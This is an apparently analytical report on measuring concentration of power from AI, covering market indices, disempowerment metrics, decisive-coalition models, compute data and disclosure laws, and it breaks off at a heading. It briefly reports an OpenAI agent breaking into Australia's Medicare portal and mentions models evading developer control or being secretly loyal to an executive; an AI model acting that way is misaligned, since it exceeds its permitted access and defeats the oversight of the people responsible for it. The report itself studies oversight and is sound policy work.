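A duopoly with equal market shares has a Gini coefficient of zero, even though any competition authority would worry about it. Anyone monitoring whether a few firms dominate should therefore rely on the HHI and treat the Gini coefficient as background.

However, the HHI of 540 greatly understates market power, because it is based on each company's share of ties, not its share of sales. A contract for a few chips and a contract for a hundred thousand both count as one tie. Nvidia's 83% of the AI chip market by value would alone produce an HHI of almost 6,900. Counting ties also limits how high the HHI can go. If each tie counts for both companies, a monopolist that supplied every customer would have only half of the total, and the HHI would barely exceed 2,500. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that weighting by revenue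 would probably show higher concentration.

Even the order of the sectors depends on the measure. Computing and hardware has the highest HHI of the sectors they examined. But their paper also finds that the HHI of the whole network is about 72 times what it would be if all companies were equal. The same calculation for computing and hardware gives a factor of about 40, which would make the sector less concentrated than the whole network.

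The trend is ambiguous too. Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising because the Gini coefficient, the share of the top 10% and the inverse of the HHI have all drifted upwards. The first two support that conclusion, but a rise in the inverse of the HHI, the equivalent number of equal firms, means less concentration. New firms can raise the Gini coefficient and lower the HHI at the same time. If ten firms have ten ties each and keep them while 90 new firms join with one tie each, the Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.43 and the HHI falls from 1,000 to about 300.

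Ties are more informative about who depends on whom. The chip manufacturer TSMC is not among the 15 companies with the most ties, but it ranks first on SpringRank, which estimates how near an organisation is to the start of the supply chain. The US government and military rank near the bottom because they mostly buy AI from others. SpringRank is useful for finding bottlenecks, but it would be badly misleading as a ranking of power, since a government can seize a factory or ban an export.

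The dataset is public and the search runs regularly, so it comes closer than the other projects to the continuous data collection a monitor needs. It records only what companies and journalists choose to publish in English, so it misses confidential agreements. It also counts Microsoft and OpenAI many times, because they appear together in 48 separate months.

### Triggers without numbers

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that monitoring is not enough without trigger conditions that signal when to intervene. It treats some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and companies, and traces how five kinds of power shift among the four: economic power, physical power, legitimate authority, control of information, and influence over how people interpret information.

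The proposed quantitative triggers include indices of market concentration, an imbalance in control over information that exceeds a defined level, and a jump in a volatility score, which would rate how quickly a balance of power might break down. The qualitative triggers include repeated failure of one actor's checks on another, an erosion of trust, and a collapse of legitimacy. The proposal also calls for the people affected to be able to report that a check is failing, so that detection does not depend on abstract figures alone.

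None of these triggers has a numerical threshold. For market concentration, a dashboard builder could borrow one from competition law, although that law has a different purpose. Control over information has no unit of measurement yet. The qualitative triggers need definitions, such as how many ignored court orders count as a systematic failure. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues give a good reason to settle these thresholds and definitions early. Without agreed diagnostics, policymakers may mistake a temporary surge of power for a lasting change, or the reverse, and so act too early or too late.

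The article also proposes a scoreboard with two dimensions, aspiration and stability. Aspiration covers freedom, opportunity and innovation, and possible indicators include the rate at which people found companies and how widely computing capacity is spread. Stability covers the balance of power and the ability to absorb shocks. Its definition requires that power not be overly concentrated, but one of the high-stability quadrants describes an orderly, predictable society in which power is concentrated. A monitor would have to score calm and the balance of power separately, because a country may be very calm when an entrenched ruler holds power and nobody can resist any more.

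### Whether using AI means losing power

Many of these proposals measure how much people use AI. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short online post, objects that such figures don't distinguish uses that empower people from uses that disempower them. Programmers who let AI write all their code haven't necessarily lost anything important, and many observers would be pleased that the work gets done. Several of Kulveit and colleagues' metrics have the same problem. A rising share of corporate decisions made by AI could mean that managers have lost control, or that they have handed over stock orders and have more time for strategy.

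The objection is sound and weakens any threshold based on adoption alone. An alarm set at 50% AI use would go off in nearly every successful industry. Adoption still has some value as an early sign, because an institution that uses no AI can't lose its influence to AI in this way. The post suggests combining adoption figures with other evidence, such as interviews with the people who use the systems.

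It also suggests asking whether people can predict what a system will do. Someone given a remote control for the universe with unlabelled buttons has enormous options but little power, because they can't predict what each button does. By the same reasoning, an artist who can carry out a particular vision is more empowered than one who picks the best of twenty generated images. Another option is to ask people whether they feel disempowered, which is easy but may fail in the most serious cases. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux says that losing agency to AI might feel like a convenience or a relief. He also says that AI has in many ways increased his own agency, because he can now build software he couldn't have built before.

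Boudreaux proposes monitoring how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the AI's authority covers. Override rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Suppose two benefits offices each review 1,000 AI decisions and override 20. Staff in the first office caught all 20 of the AI's mistakes, while staff in the second caught only 20 of 100. Both offices have an override rate of 2%, but only the first is supervising the AI effectively.

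The online post's remedy for this is to send reviewers decisions they ought to reject and count how many they approve. With 50 planted errors, the first office would catch nearly all and the second around ten. This is probably the best available test of whether human approval is a meaningful check. One commenter on the post thinks it would catch many failures but warns that it will mainly cover those testers expect. It also leaves out institutional causes of failure, such as staff who notice a problem but fear liability if they report it.

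*Who's in Charge?* (2026) rates real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, on their potential to disempower the user, from none to severe. On the scale for actions, asking for advice on a minor matter, such as whether to send a message now, counts as mild. Regularly handing over significant but isolated decisions is moderate, and handing over many decisions across different parts of life is severe. Other scales cover distorted beliefs, value judgements and reliance on the AI.

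Grades like these distinguish a programmer who uses AI to save time from a person who can no longer decide anything without it, which adoption figures can't do. However, they describe individual dependence, and power concentration is about what people can do together. Citizens may ask an AI about every purchase and still be able to vote a government out, while a ruler whose police rely on AI may govern people who never use a chatbot.

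### Humans in decisive coalitions

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) contains the proposal that deals most directly with collective power. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle the outcome when they agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

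In a committee of five that decides by simple majority, for example, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. The table shows what happens if AI systems take over the seats one by one.

| Members | Coalitions of humans only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 humans | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 humans, 1 AI | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 humans, 2 AI | 1 | 9 | 0 |
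| 2 humans, 3 AI | 0 | 9 | 1 |

The size of the minimal coalitions stays at three throughout, so it doesn't reflect the shift, but their composition changes immediately. After the first replacement, six of the ten coalitions include an AI, although the humans could still easily outvote it. The third replacement is the critical one, because the AI systems can then decide without any human, while the humans need at least one AI to reach a decision. Measured by the share of human members, this step would be only a drop from 60% to 40%.

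Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure, but they don't specify a level. Their model suggests two forms a minimum could take. One rule would require every decisive coalition to include a human. A stricter rule would require that humans can always decide by themselves. In the majority committee, both rules fail when the third AI member is added. If decisions needed four votes out of five, the stricter rule would fail at the second AI member, but the first would still hold with three.

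The report describes three ways people lose agency. Humans can drop out of the group that decides, AI systems can join it, or AI can shape which options the group considers. In the last case, all five committee members may be human and vote freely on a shortlist, while an AI has removed the options they would have preferred. Counting votes doesn't reveal this, so a monitor would have to treat drawing up the shortlist as a separate decision and ask who was decisive in it.

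In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. That coalition could consist of AI systems or a lone dictator, so the model is more relevant to AI power concentration than its focus on humans and AI suggests. A simple count of humans can miss this kind of concentration. If all three AI members of the committee obey the same director, that director commands a majority alone. A monitor therefore needs to record whose instructions each AI system in a coalition follows.

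The coalition measure works best where decision rules are written down, as in a parliament or a company board. In a ministry, whoever drafts the papers may have the real influence, and an official who signs everything the AI prepares would still count as a human in the coalition. Planting errors in the AI's drafts could help identify such officials. RAND reports that Boudreaux and his colleagues are now developing "agency audits", which would assess how each new AI model affects human decision-making where people use it.

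### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What it measures | How it combines measures | Numbers so far | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Power Disparity Index | Power of each group of actors over each other group | Six entries per relationship, with adding up optional | None | None |
| CORDA | Vulnerability of countries to backsliding that AI makes worse | Mean of five drivers | Scores for 27 countries | None |
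| Metrics of Kulveit and colleagues | Human influence on the economy, culture and politics | A list, without a formula | Some existing statistics, such as labour's share of income | None |
| Dashboard of AI influence | AI's influence on economic, cultural and social systems | Side by side, with news | Gathers existing metrics | None stated |
| Supply-chain map | Publicly reported ties between organisations | Network measures, Gini coefficient and HHI | More than 37,000 ties | None |
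| *Digital Gorilla* framework | Balance of power among people, state, companies and AI | Scoreboard with two dimensions | None | Kinds of trigger, without levels |
| Grading of AI conversations | Potential of a conversation to disempower the user | Separate scales from none to severe | Grades for real conversations | Grades, with no action attached |
| Coalition measure | Who can settle a group's decisions | Three metrics of decisive coalitions | A formal model | Calls for minimum human participation, without a level |

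## What cannot be tracked with today's data

All these designs depend on figures that a few companies and governments hold. A usable figure can be missing because nobody has measured it, its holder keeps it secret, organisations publish it in forms that don't allow comparison, or researchers can't agree what to measure. A law that makes companies publish what they know would help mainly against secrecy, so a monitor needs to know why a figure is missing.

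### Who owns the chips and who uses them

The research group Epoch AI publishes the best public estimates of computing capacity. Its *AI Chip Owners* covers the largest companies quarter by quarter from 2022 and converts their chips into a common unit, the Nvidia H100. A Google chip that performs 2.3 times as many operations as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100s. By this measure, Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

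Stead and Hobbs' figure, which gives over two-thirds to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, is probably too high. In an earlier summary, Epoch AI gave about two-thirds to all five companies combined. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google at about 5 million H100s, or a quarter of the world total, and longform.social reports Epoch's totals for Microsoft (just under 3.5 million) and Amazon (roughly 2.5 million). On these figures, the three would together hold about 55%. They control two-thirds of the cloud computing market, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, but that market includes a lot of ordinary computing.

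The same three companies have different shares on other measures. Lightwave's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google command 63% of the cloud infrastructure services market* reports their market share, while CRN's *Hyperscale Data Centers Hit 1,300* reports that they hold 58% of the capacity of the largest data centres. They would exceed a 60% threshold on the first measure but not the second, so a monitor has to specify the measure as well as the threshold.

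Epoch AI's data on chip ownership have several gaps. Nvidia says its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data centre revenue, and Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that revenue among them. The dataset leaves out smuggled chips and doesn't record where chips are. It also puts all Chinese buyers into one category, so it can't show whether one Chinese company is pulling ahead or how much the Chinese state controls. This last gap is serious, given the risk that an autocracy takes the lead in AI.

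A dashboard that tracks who owns computing capacity, rather than who uses it, would also barely show OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much capacity five leading developers had available in December 2025.

| Developer | Central estimate, in H100s | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
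| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

At the extremes of these intervals, either OpenAI or Google DeepMind could have twice the other's capacity. This is unlikely, since both estimates would have to be badly wrong in opposite directions. But an alert triggered when one developer has 1.5 times the capacity of the next would be unreliable with these figures.

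The capacity estimates are also old by the time they appear. Epoch published its estimates for December in September 2026. OpenAI, the only one of the five companies to have disclosed its capacity over time, roughly quadrupled its computing power in 2025. At that pace, capacity nearly triples in nine months.

### What the yearly reports cover

Stanford University's AI Index is the best-known yearly compilation. Its chapter *Research and Development* (Stanford HAI, 2026) attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to industry and one to academia. Developers released 80 of the 95 without their training code. The list comes from Epoch, whose staff choose models by criteria such as technical advance and number of citations, so it doesn't cover every model. The chapter counts 50 American and 30 Chinese models, while Stanford HAI's web page for the same chapter gives 59 and 35. Epoch keeps adding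 models to its database, which may explain the difference. Anyone tracking these counts would have to recalculate earlier years each time to avoid mistaking additions to the list for growth.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the size of several of their most resource-intensive models, or how long they trained them. Epoch estimates training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, from hardware and usage patterns or from the model's design. If it can't use either method, it can infer compute from benchmark scores. If a dashboard showed such an estimate beside the same model's scores, the two would not be independent evidence.

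Outside estimates can also be wrong in the same direction for years. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind its Claude models. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* that he put most of the year's models below 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. Anthropic had withheld the figures because publishing them would put it at a competitive disadvantage.

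*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on a 100-point scale for how much they disclose, which helps show where data is missing. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people use their models and what effects this has. IBM got 95, xAI and Midjourney got 14 each, and the average was 40.7, down from 58 in 2024. That drop is hard to interpret because the 2025 edition also changed the indicators and added companies. A clearer sign of declining disclosure is that AI21 Labs published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

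The nonprofit Partnership on AI has a narrower survey of use and effects. It reviewed more than 150 documents to see whether 13 developers share usage information and report incidents, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). Like the Stanford-led index, the survey measures disclosure, so a company with a high score may still be very powerful.

### Released and unreleased models

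To measure how far a company's internal systems are ahead of those available to others, a monitor would need to test both on the same tasks, soon after the internal system is first used. No regular public series appears to report such tests. The closest thing is a pair of curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026.

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a curve of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later training that turns it into an assistant. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's curve in November and suggested using such measures to pace AI development. Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, it runs up to the company's latest internal models, but the heights of the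 two curves can't be compared because each company uses its own data and units. A lower loss may reflect a better model or easier test text.

For their losses to be comparable, the two companies would have to measure them in the same unit and on the same text, which neither had trained on. More disclosure of the same kind wouldn't help. An outside body could supply the text and keep it secret. Even then, loss would leave out the skills a model gains from later reinforcement learning, such as writing code and solving scientific problems, so a monitor would still need common tests of finished systems.

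### How much of the research AI does

The share of a company's research done by its own AI is one of the most important figures for early warning. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* finds that public evidence on this depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) add in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the companies are best placed to measure it and that outsiders' inferences would be far less reliable. But each company has reason not to publish first, because its figures could help competitors or attract regulators.

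Secrecy is the main obstacle in the best-documented case. METR, an evaluation organisation, received extensive internal data from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the main finding was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Readers can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could speed up other developers.

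That reason is plausible, so inspection is a better remedy than forcing companies to publish everything. METR, for example, had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a similar approach for computing capacity, in which companies would regularly publish how they divide it between customers, research and other uses, and an independent auditor would check the figures.

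*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with only industry-wide totals made public. Totals would show whether AI is taking over research, but not whether one company is pulling ahead of the others. A monitor of power concentration would also need to know the gap between the top two companies, which it could publish without naming them.

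External review can be slow even when reviewers have good access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months after that date.

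Besides the secrecy, there is disagreement about what to measure. Chan and colleagues cite Google's statement that AI generates 50% of its new code. OraCore's *Anthropic's own data says AI is already building AI* puts AI's share of Anthropic's merged code at more than 80% in May 2026, while a headline in The Decoder gives over 90%. Such shares are a poor measure of research speed. METR (2026) notes that AI may write longer code for the same function, and that much of it may be low-value code nobody would have written before.

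Measuring the speed-up in staff work is better, but researchers disagree on how large it must be to double overall progress. METR guesses that progress would double when AI makes researchers about 3.5 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the figure at around 5, reads a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project as implying about 8, and takes Anthropic's own statement to imply about 40. These estimates differ partly because they don't all define the staff speed-up in the same way. If staff worked five times as fast, progress would have doubled by Redwood's estimate but would be nowhere near doubling by the figure inferred from Anthropic's statement.

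Even if companies published all their data, people would still dispute how much of AI research is automated. Settling this requires an agreed definition and experiments that time the same work with and without AI. Until then, thresholds for automation are ambiguous. For example, Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners revise their assumptions once AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. Measured by the share of code AI writes, Google would be right at that level and Anthropic well past it. Chan and colleagues propose combining 14 measures, including the share of research spending that goes to computing and other capital, and how researchers spend their time.

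Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* provides some of the missing data. The company reports how much of its research AI performs, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it allocates compute, and it plans to give outside evaluators access. These measures cover only one company, which can stop reporting them.

### Who gives the orders, and who could do without AI

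Company documents may describe how a model should behave, but outsiders can rarely tell who could change that behaviour. Developers presumably keep records of who has access to what, and they have good reason not to publish names that spies could use. A monitor could instead ask for the size of the smallest group able to alter a model and put it to use without anyone else's approval, following Moon and Boudreaux's idea of minimal coalitions. That number is three if a change needs a researcher, a reviewer and a security officer, but one if an administrator can use an emergency account to bypass the reviews. The permissions of AI systems, another of Chan and colleagues' measures, also matter, because an AI reviewer that obeys the researcher does not provide an independent check.

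US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, and the UK has a public register of algorithmic tools. These are useful for tracking AI in civil administration, but an entry can be a tool that summarises meetings or one that helps decide benefit claims, so the number of entries is a poor measure of power. The US inventories also leave out the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Information about military use tends to come from contracts, leaks and public disputes, such as the one between Anthropic and the US Department of War that Stead and Hobbs call a warning shot. Police use is similarly hard to piece together.

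In *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, Daly (2026) proposes that public bodies state, before signing a contract for an AI system, who can suspend it. These statements would cost little and would fill part of the gap in data on control, but they wouldn't show whether a public body could still function after a suspension.

No government appears to publish how well its officials could work without AI, and probably few have tried to find out. Disclosure and inspection don't help if nobody has measured this. A ministry could measure it in a drill by switching the system off for a day and counting how many cases staff complete correctly and on time. An office that normally handles 1,000 claims a day could carry on through a dispute with its supplier if it managed 700 in the drill, but if it managed only 50, the supplier or whoever controls the system would have strong leverage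 over it.

A second drill could switch the office to another company's model. An office that passes this drill but fails the first has little to fear from its supplier, though it may still lack enough people to refuse an unlawful order. Drills on live services could harm claimants, so an office would have to start with copies of old cases.

### Whether it is too early to start

One could conclude from these gaps that monitoring is premature. An index built now would mostly cover chips and models, because those are what Epoch and Stanford count. If the breakdown in Forethought's newsletter is roughly right, more than half the risk involves a head of government. The data are worst there, so a low score would reassure people about a risk nobody had measured. The error over Claude's training compute is also a reason not to attach penalties to outside estimates.

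One argument for publishing a poor index is that doing so can improve the data. The best test is the Transparency Index, whose organisers asked companies to submit reports for the 2024 edition. Wan and colleagues count new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators per company, and every company assessed in both years disclosed something new. The later decline suggests that publicity alone doesn't keep companies transparent, and Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the most opaque topics.

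Waiting also means losing evidence, because nobody can reconstruct later how well a ministry worked without AI in 2026. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for serious contingencies without first agreeing on how likely they are. The sceptic is right that today's data can't support a composite index with automatic consequences. But a dashboard that leaves the unknown cells blank could start now, and a rise in the number of blanks from one year to the next would itself be a finding.

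In the table, "good" means regular figures precise enough to show a trend, "fair" means regular figures with large gaps or errors, "poor" means occasional or indirect evidence, and "none" means no known public figures.

| Indicator | Best public evidence | Frequency | Availability | Main cause of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned by large US companies | Epoch AI | Quarterly figures | Good | Secret sales data |
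| Chips owned by individual Chinese companies or by states | Combined Chinese total from Epoch AI | Quarterly figures | Poor | Secrecy |
| Computing capacity each developer uses | Epoch AI | Year-end figures | Fair | Secrecy |
| Notable models by country and sector | Stanford HAI | Yearly | Fair | No agreed definition of "notable" |
| What developers disclose | Wan and colleagues | Three editions, 2023–2025 | Fair | Indicators that change between editions |
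| Gap between internal and released models | Loss curves from OpenAI and Anthropic | Irregular | Poor | Figures that don't allow comparison |
| AI's share of a developer's research | Anthropic and METR | Irregular | Poor | No agreed measure, and secrecy |
| Smallest group that can alter a model | No known series | – | None | Secrecy |
| AI use in the civil service | Government inventories | Varies by country | Fair | Entries that don't allow comparison |
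| AI use by armed forces and police | Contracts and news reports | Irregular | Poor | Secrecy |
| Officials' ability to work without AI | No known series | – | None | Nobody measures it |

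## Disclosure laws that could supply the data

A disclosure mandate is a legal duty to report specified information to the public or an authority. It can't supply a figure nobody has measured, such as how well a ministry works without AI, unless it also requires someone to measure it.

Several disclosure rules now cover AI developers and public bodies that use AI. They were written mainly to reduce safety risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Laws on share sales, lobbying and public contracts are much older and rarely mention AI, but the filings they require often reveal more about who controls a company or supplies a government.

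| Mandate | Who reports, and to whom | How often | What the public sees | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers, to the European Commission's AI Office | When a model passes a size threshold, on request, and after serious incidents | A summary of training data and a list of the riskiest models | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
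| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Suppliers and public bodies, to an EU database | Before sale or use | Most entries, but not those on policing and migration | The same maximum for suppliers; each member state decides whether to fine public bodies |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers, to the public and the state's Office of Emergency Services | With each new model, about every three months on internal use, and within 15 days of an incident | Safety frameworks and model reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
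| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, to the public and an office in the state's financial regulator | Much as in California, but within 72 hours of an incident | Safety frameworks and model reports | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| US agency inventories | Civilian federal agencies, to the White House budget office | Yearly | A public version of each inventory | None |
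| US securities law | Companies that sell shares to the public, to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Quarterly, yearly and after major events | Nearly everything, apart from some contract terms | Fines, investor lawsuits, and prison for fraud |
| US lobbying law | Lobbying firms and companies with their own lobbyists, to Congress | Quarterly | Everything they file | Up to $200,000, and prison for corrupt violations |
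| US contract records | Federal agencies, to a public database | Continuously, with a 90-day delay for defence | Unclassified contracts | None |

### The EU AI Act

The Act's duties on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and underlie chatbots, have applied since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. Developers must record a model's size, training compute and energy use, some of which leading companies no longer publish. But developers hand over these records only when the AI Office or a national authority asks, and officials must keep trade secrets confidential.

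A developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks when a model's training passes 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the Act presumes a systemic risk. Many developers show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which requires them to examine four such risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. None of these covers a company or government that gains too much power from a model that works as intended. The Act comes closest to addressing power in its criteria for designating further models as systemic risks, which include the number of users. The Commission presumes that a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU has a high impact on the market. A monitor could use that count to judge, at least partly, how dependent businesses are on a model.

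The Act requires little disclosure about unreleased systems. One of its recitals suggests that a model used only for a company's internal processes generally falls outside these duties. A developer could therefore probably keep its strongest research system in-house without telling the AI Office.

The database of high-risk systems would be more useful for tracking governments, because public bodies have to register such systems before using them. However, entries on policing, migration and border control contain less detail and go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national supervisors can read. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The public part of the database will cover AI in the offices that award benefits and school places, but not in most of the bodies that can use force. The Commission could narrow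 this gap slightly by publishing the number of entries in the secure section for each country every year.

Even the public part will come late. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay most of them, including registration, until December 2027. The delay is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025. The Commission had also wanted to abolish registration for systems that work in a high-risk area but that their suppliers judge harmless. The negotiators kept that requirement, without which a supplier could have taken a system out of public view by assessing it as low-risk.

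### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the AI law most relevant to internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of its own AI systems inside the company, including unreleased ones. The law applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and places the heaviest duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. About every three months, these large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

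SB 53's quarterly reports would be frequent enough for a monitor, but their contents would not help it much. They cover catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's control. A developer whose unreleased model is a year ahead of its rivals and obeys the chief executive perfectly may have nothing to report. The reports are also exempt from California's public records law. SB 53 protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks, but it doesn't clearly protect an engineer who finds that the company's models are secretly loyal to its chief executive.

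Even safety incidents can fall outside the definitions. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. OpenAI learned of this in August 2026, told the Australian government on 10 September through a public mailbox, and days later left the case off a list of incidents it published. SB 53 might not have required a faster report, because most of the incidents it covers involve death, injury or a clear increase in catastrophic risk.

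New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. Amendments have since brought it close to California's law. Large developers will also have to give the state information about who owns them, which is unusual in an AI safety law and would help a monitor track companies that aren't publicly traded.

President Trump has tried to override state laws of this kind. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. He also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting standard that would displace conflicting state rules. But an executive order can't repeal a state law. Duball reported on 30 September 2026, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, that Congress was at an impasse and that Trump still opposed federal legislation.

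*Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) describes a bill in Congress by Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs that would set a federal minimum and leave states free to go further. Testers assigned by the government would check models before release or broad internal use, which would produce some of the missing data on unreleased systems. In California, an expert report that Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned proposes that state-licensed auditors continuously oversee the largest developers.

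### Inventories of AI in the US government

Federal agencies' yearly AI inventories are meant to promote efficient and trustworthy use of AI, but they also contain evidence about power. Agencies must identify high-impact uses, in which an AI system's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. These uses need safeguards such as human oversight, unless a senior official grants a waiver. A monitor could count the waivers, since a steady rise would suggest that human checks are weakening.

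The rules have serious exemptions. They leave out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, and AI in national security systems elsewhere in government. Guidance from 2024 did require aggregate figures on uses that agencies didn't list individually, including those in the Defense Department, but the Trump administration replaced that guidance in April 2025. Congress could require such totals by law at little cost and without revealing any individual system.

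### What Anthropic's share sale revealed

Securities law reveals who controls a company better than most AI laws do, because it protects investors, who want to know who will run the company they are buying into. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before the company sold shares to the public, describes a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters. The share belongs to a company whose members are seven of Anthropic's co-founders. A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects and can remove a majority of the board.

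Buyers of ordinary shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Amazon and Google hold shares that normally carry no votes. Unequal voting rights are too common to justify an alarm by themselves, since 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of shares.

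The filing contains enough detail to apply Moon and Boudreaux's coalition measure. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) points out that any four of the seven founders can direct the controlling share, so there are 35 minimal decisive coalitions. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share follows the split among ordinary shareholders. It lapses if fewer than three founders are members for 90 days. With three founders left, any two could control it, so a monitor would have to recalculate the number of coalitions whenever a founder left. An HHI of votes would be misleading. If the other votes were widely spread, it would be about 2,500, the same as for four equal holders, even though one share decides every ordinary vote.

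The trust's hold over the board is a real check on the founders, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left. A dashboard should therefore record who holds control today and the conditions under which it can pass to another group.

An amended filing of 2 November added third-quarter results. Revenue rose to $17 billion, but growth slowed and the company returned to an operating loss, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Euronews' *Anthropic swings to loss as massive compute bill looms over IPO* (2026) puts the company's future compute bill at $895 billion, about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Such commitments help a monitor estimate a developer's future computing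 capacity and how heavily it depends on its suppliers.

Here too, a monitor has to keep its definitions constant. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported $417 billion in commitments, counting only leases. A week later, Mowshowitz used the same October filing to put all compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Comparing the two figures could make it look as if the commitments had doubled within days.

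Filings like these don't show who inside the company can alter a model or use the strongest unreleased one. A developer that stays private files nothing comparable. Google's parent company does file, but it reports for the whole group, so outsiders can't see its AI laboratory's computing budget.

### Lobbying and public contracts

US lobbying reports show how much a company spent in a quarter, which bills it tried to influence and which agencies or chambers of Congress its lobbyists contacted, but not which officials. Companies also don't have to list an executive who spends less than a fifth of their working time on lobbying. Görgen writes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dined alone with Trump two days before a White House meeting on AI, and the next day gave the Senate majority leader suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks. Quarterly reports don't have to identify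 such meetings, which may matter more than a lobbying budget.

Contract records help show which companies a government depends on. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. But spending can be a poor measure of dependence. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1, so an agency could come to depend on either without a visible rise in spending. The number of officials with accounts, or the number of cases they handle with AI, would be a better indicator. Public records also omit classified contracts, and often list only the reseller when an agency buys AI through one.

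### The White House commitment

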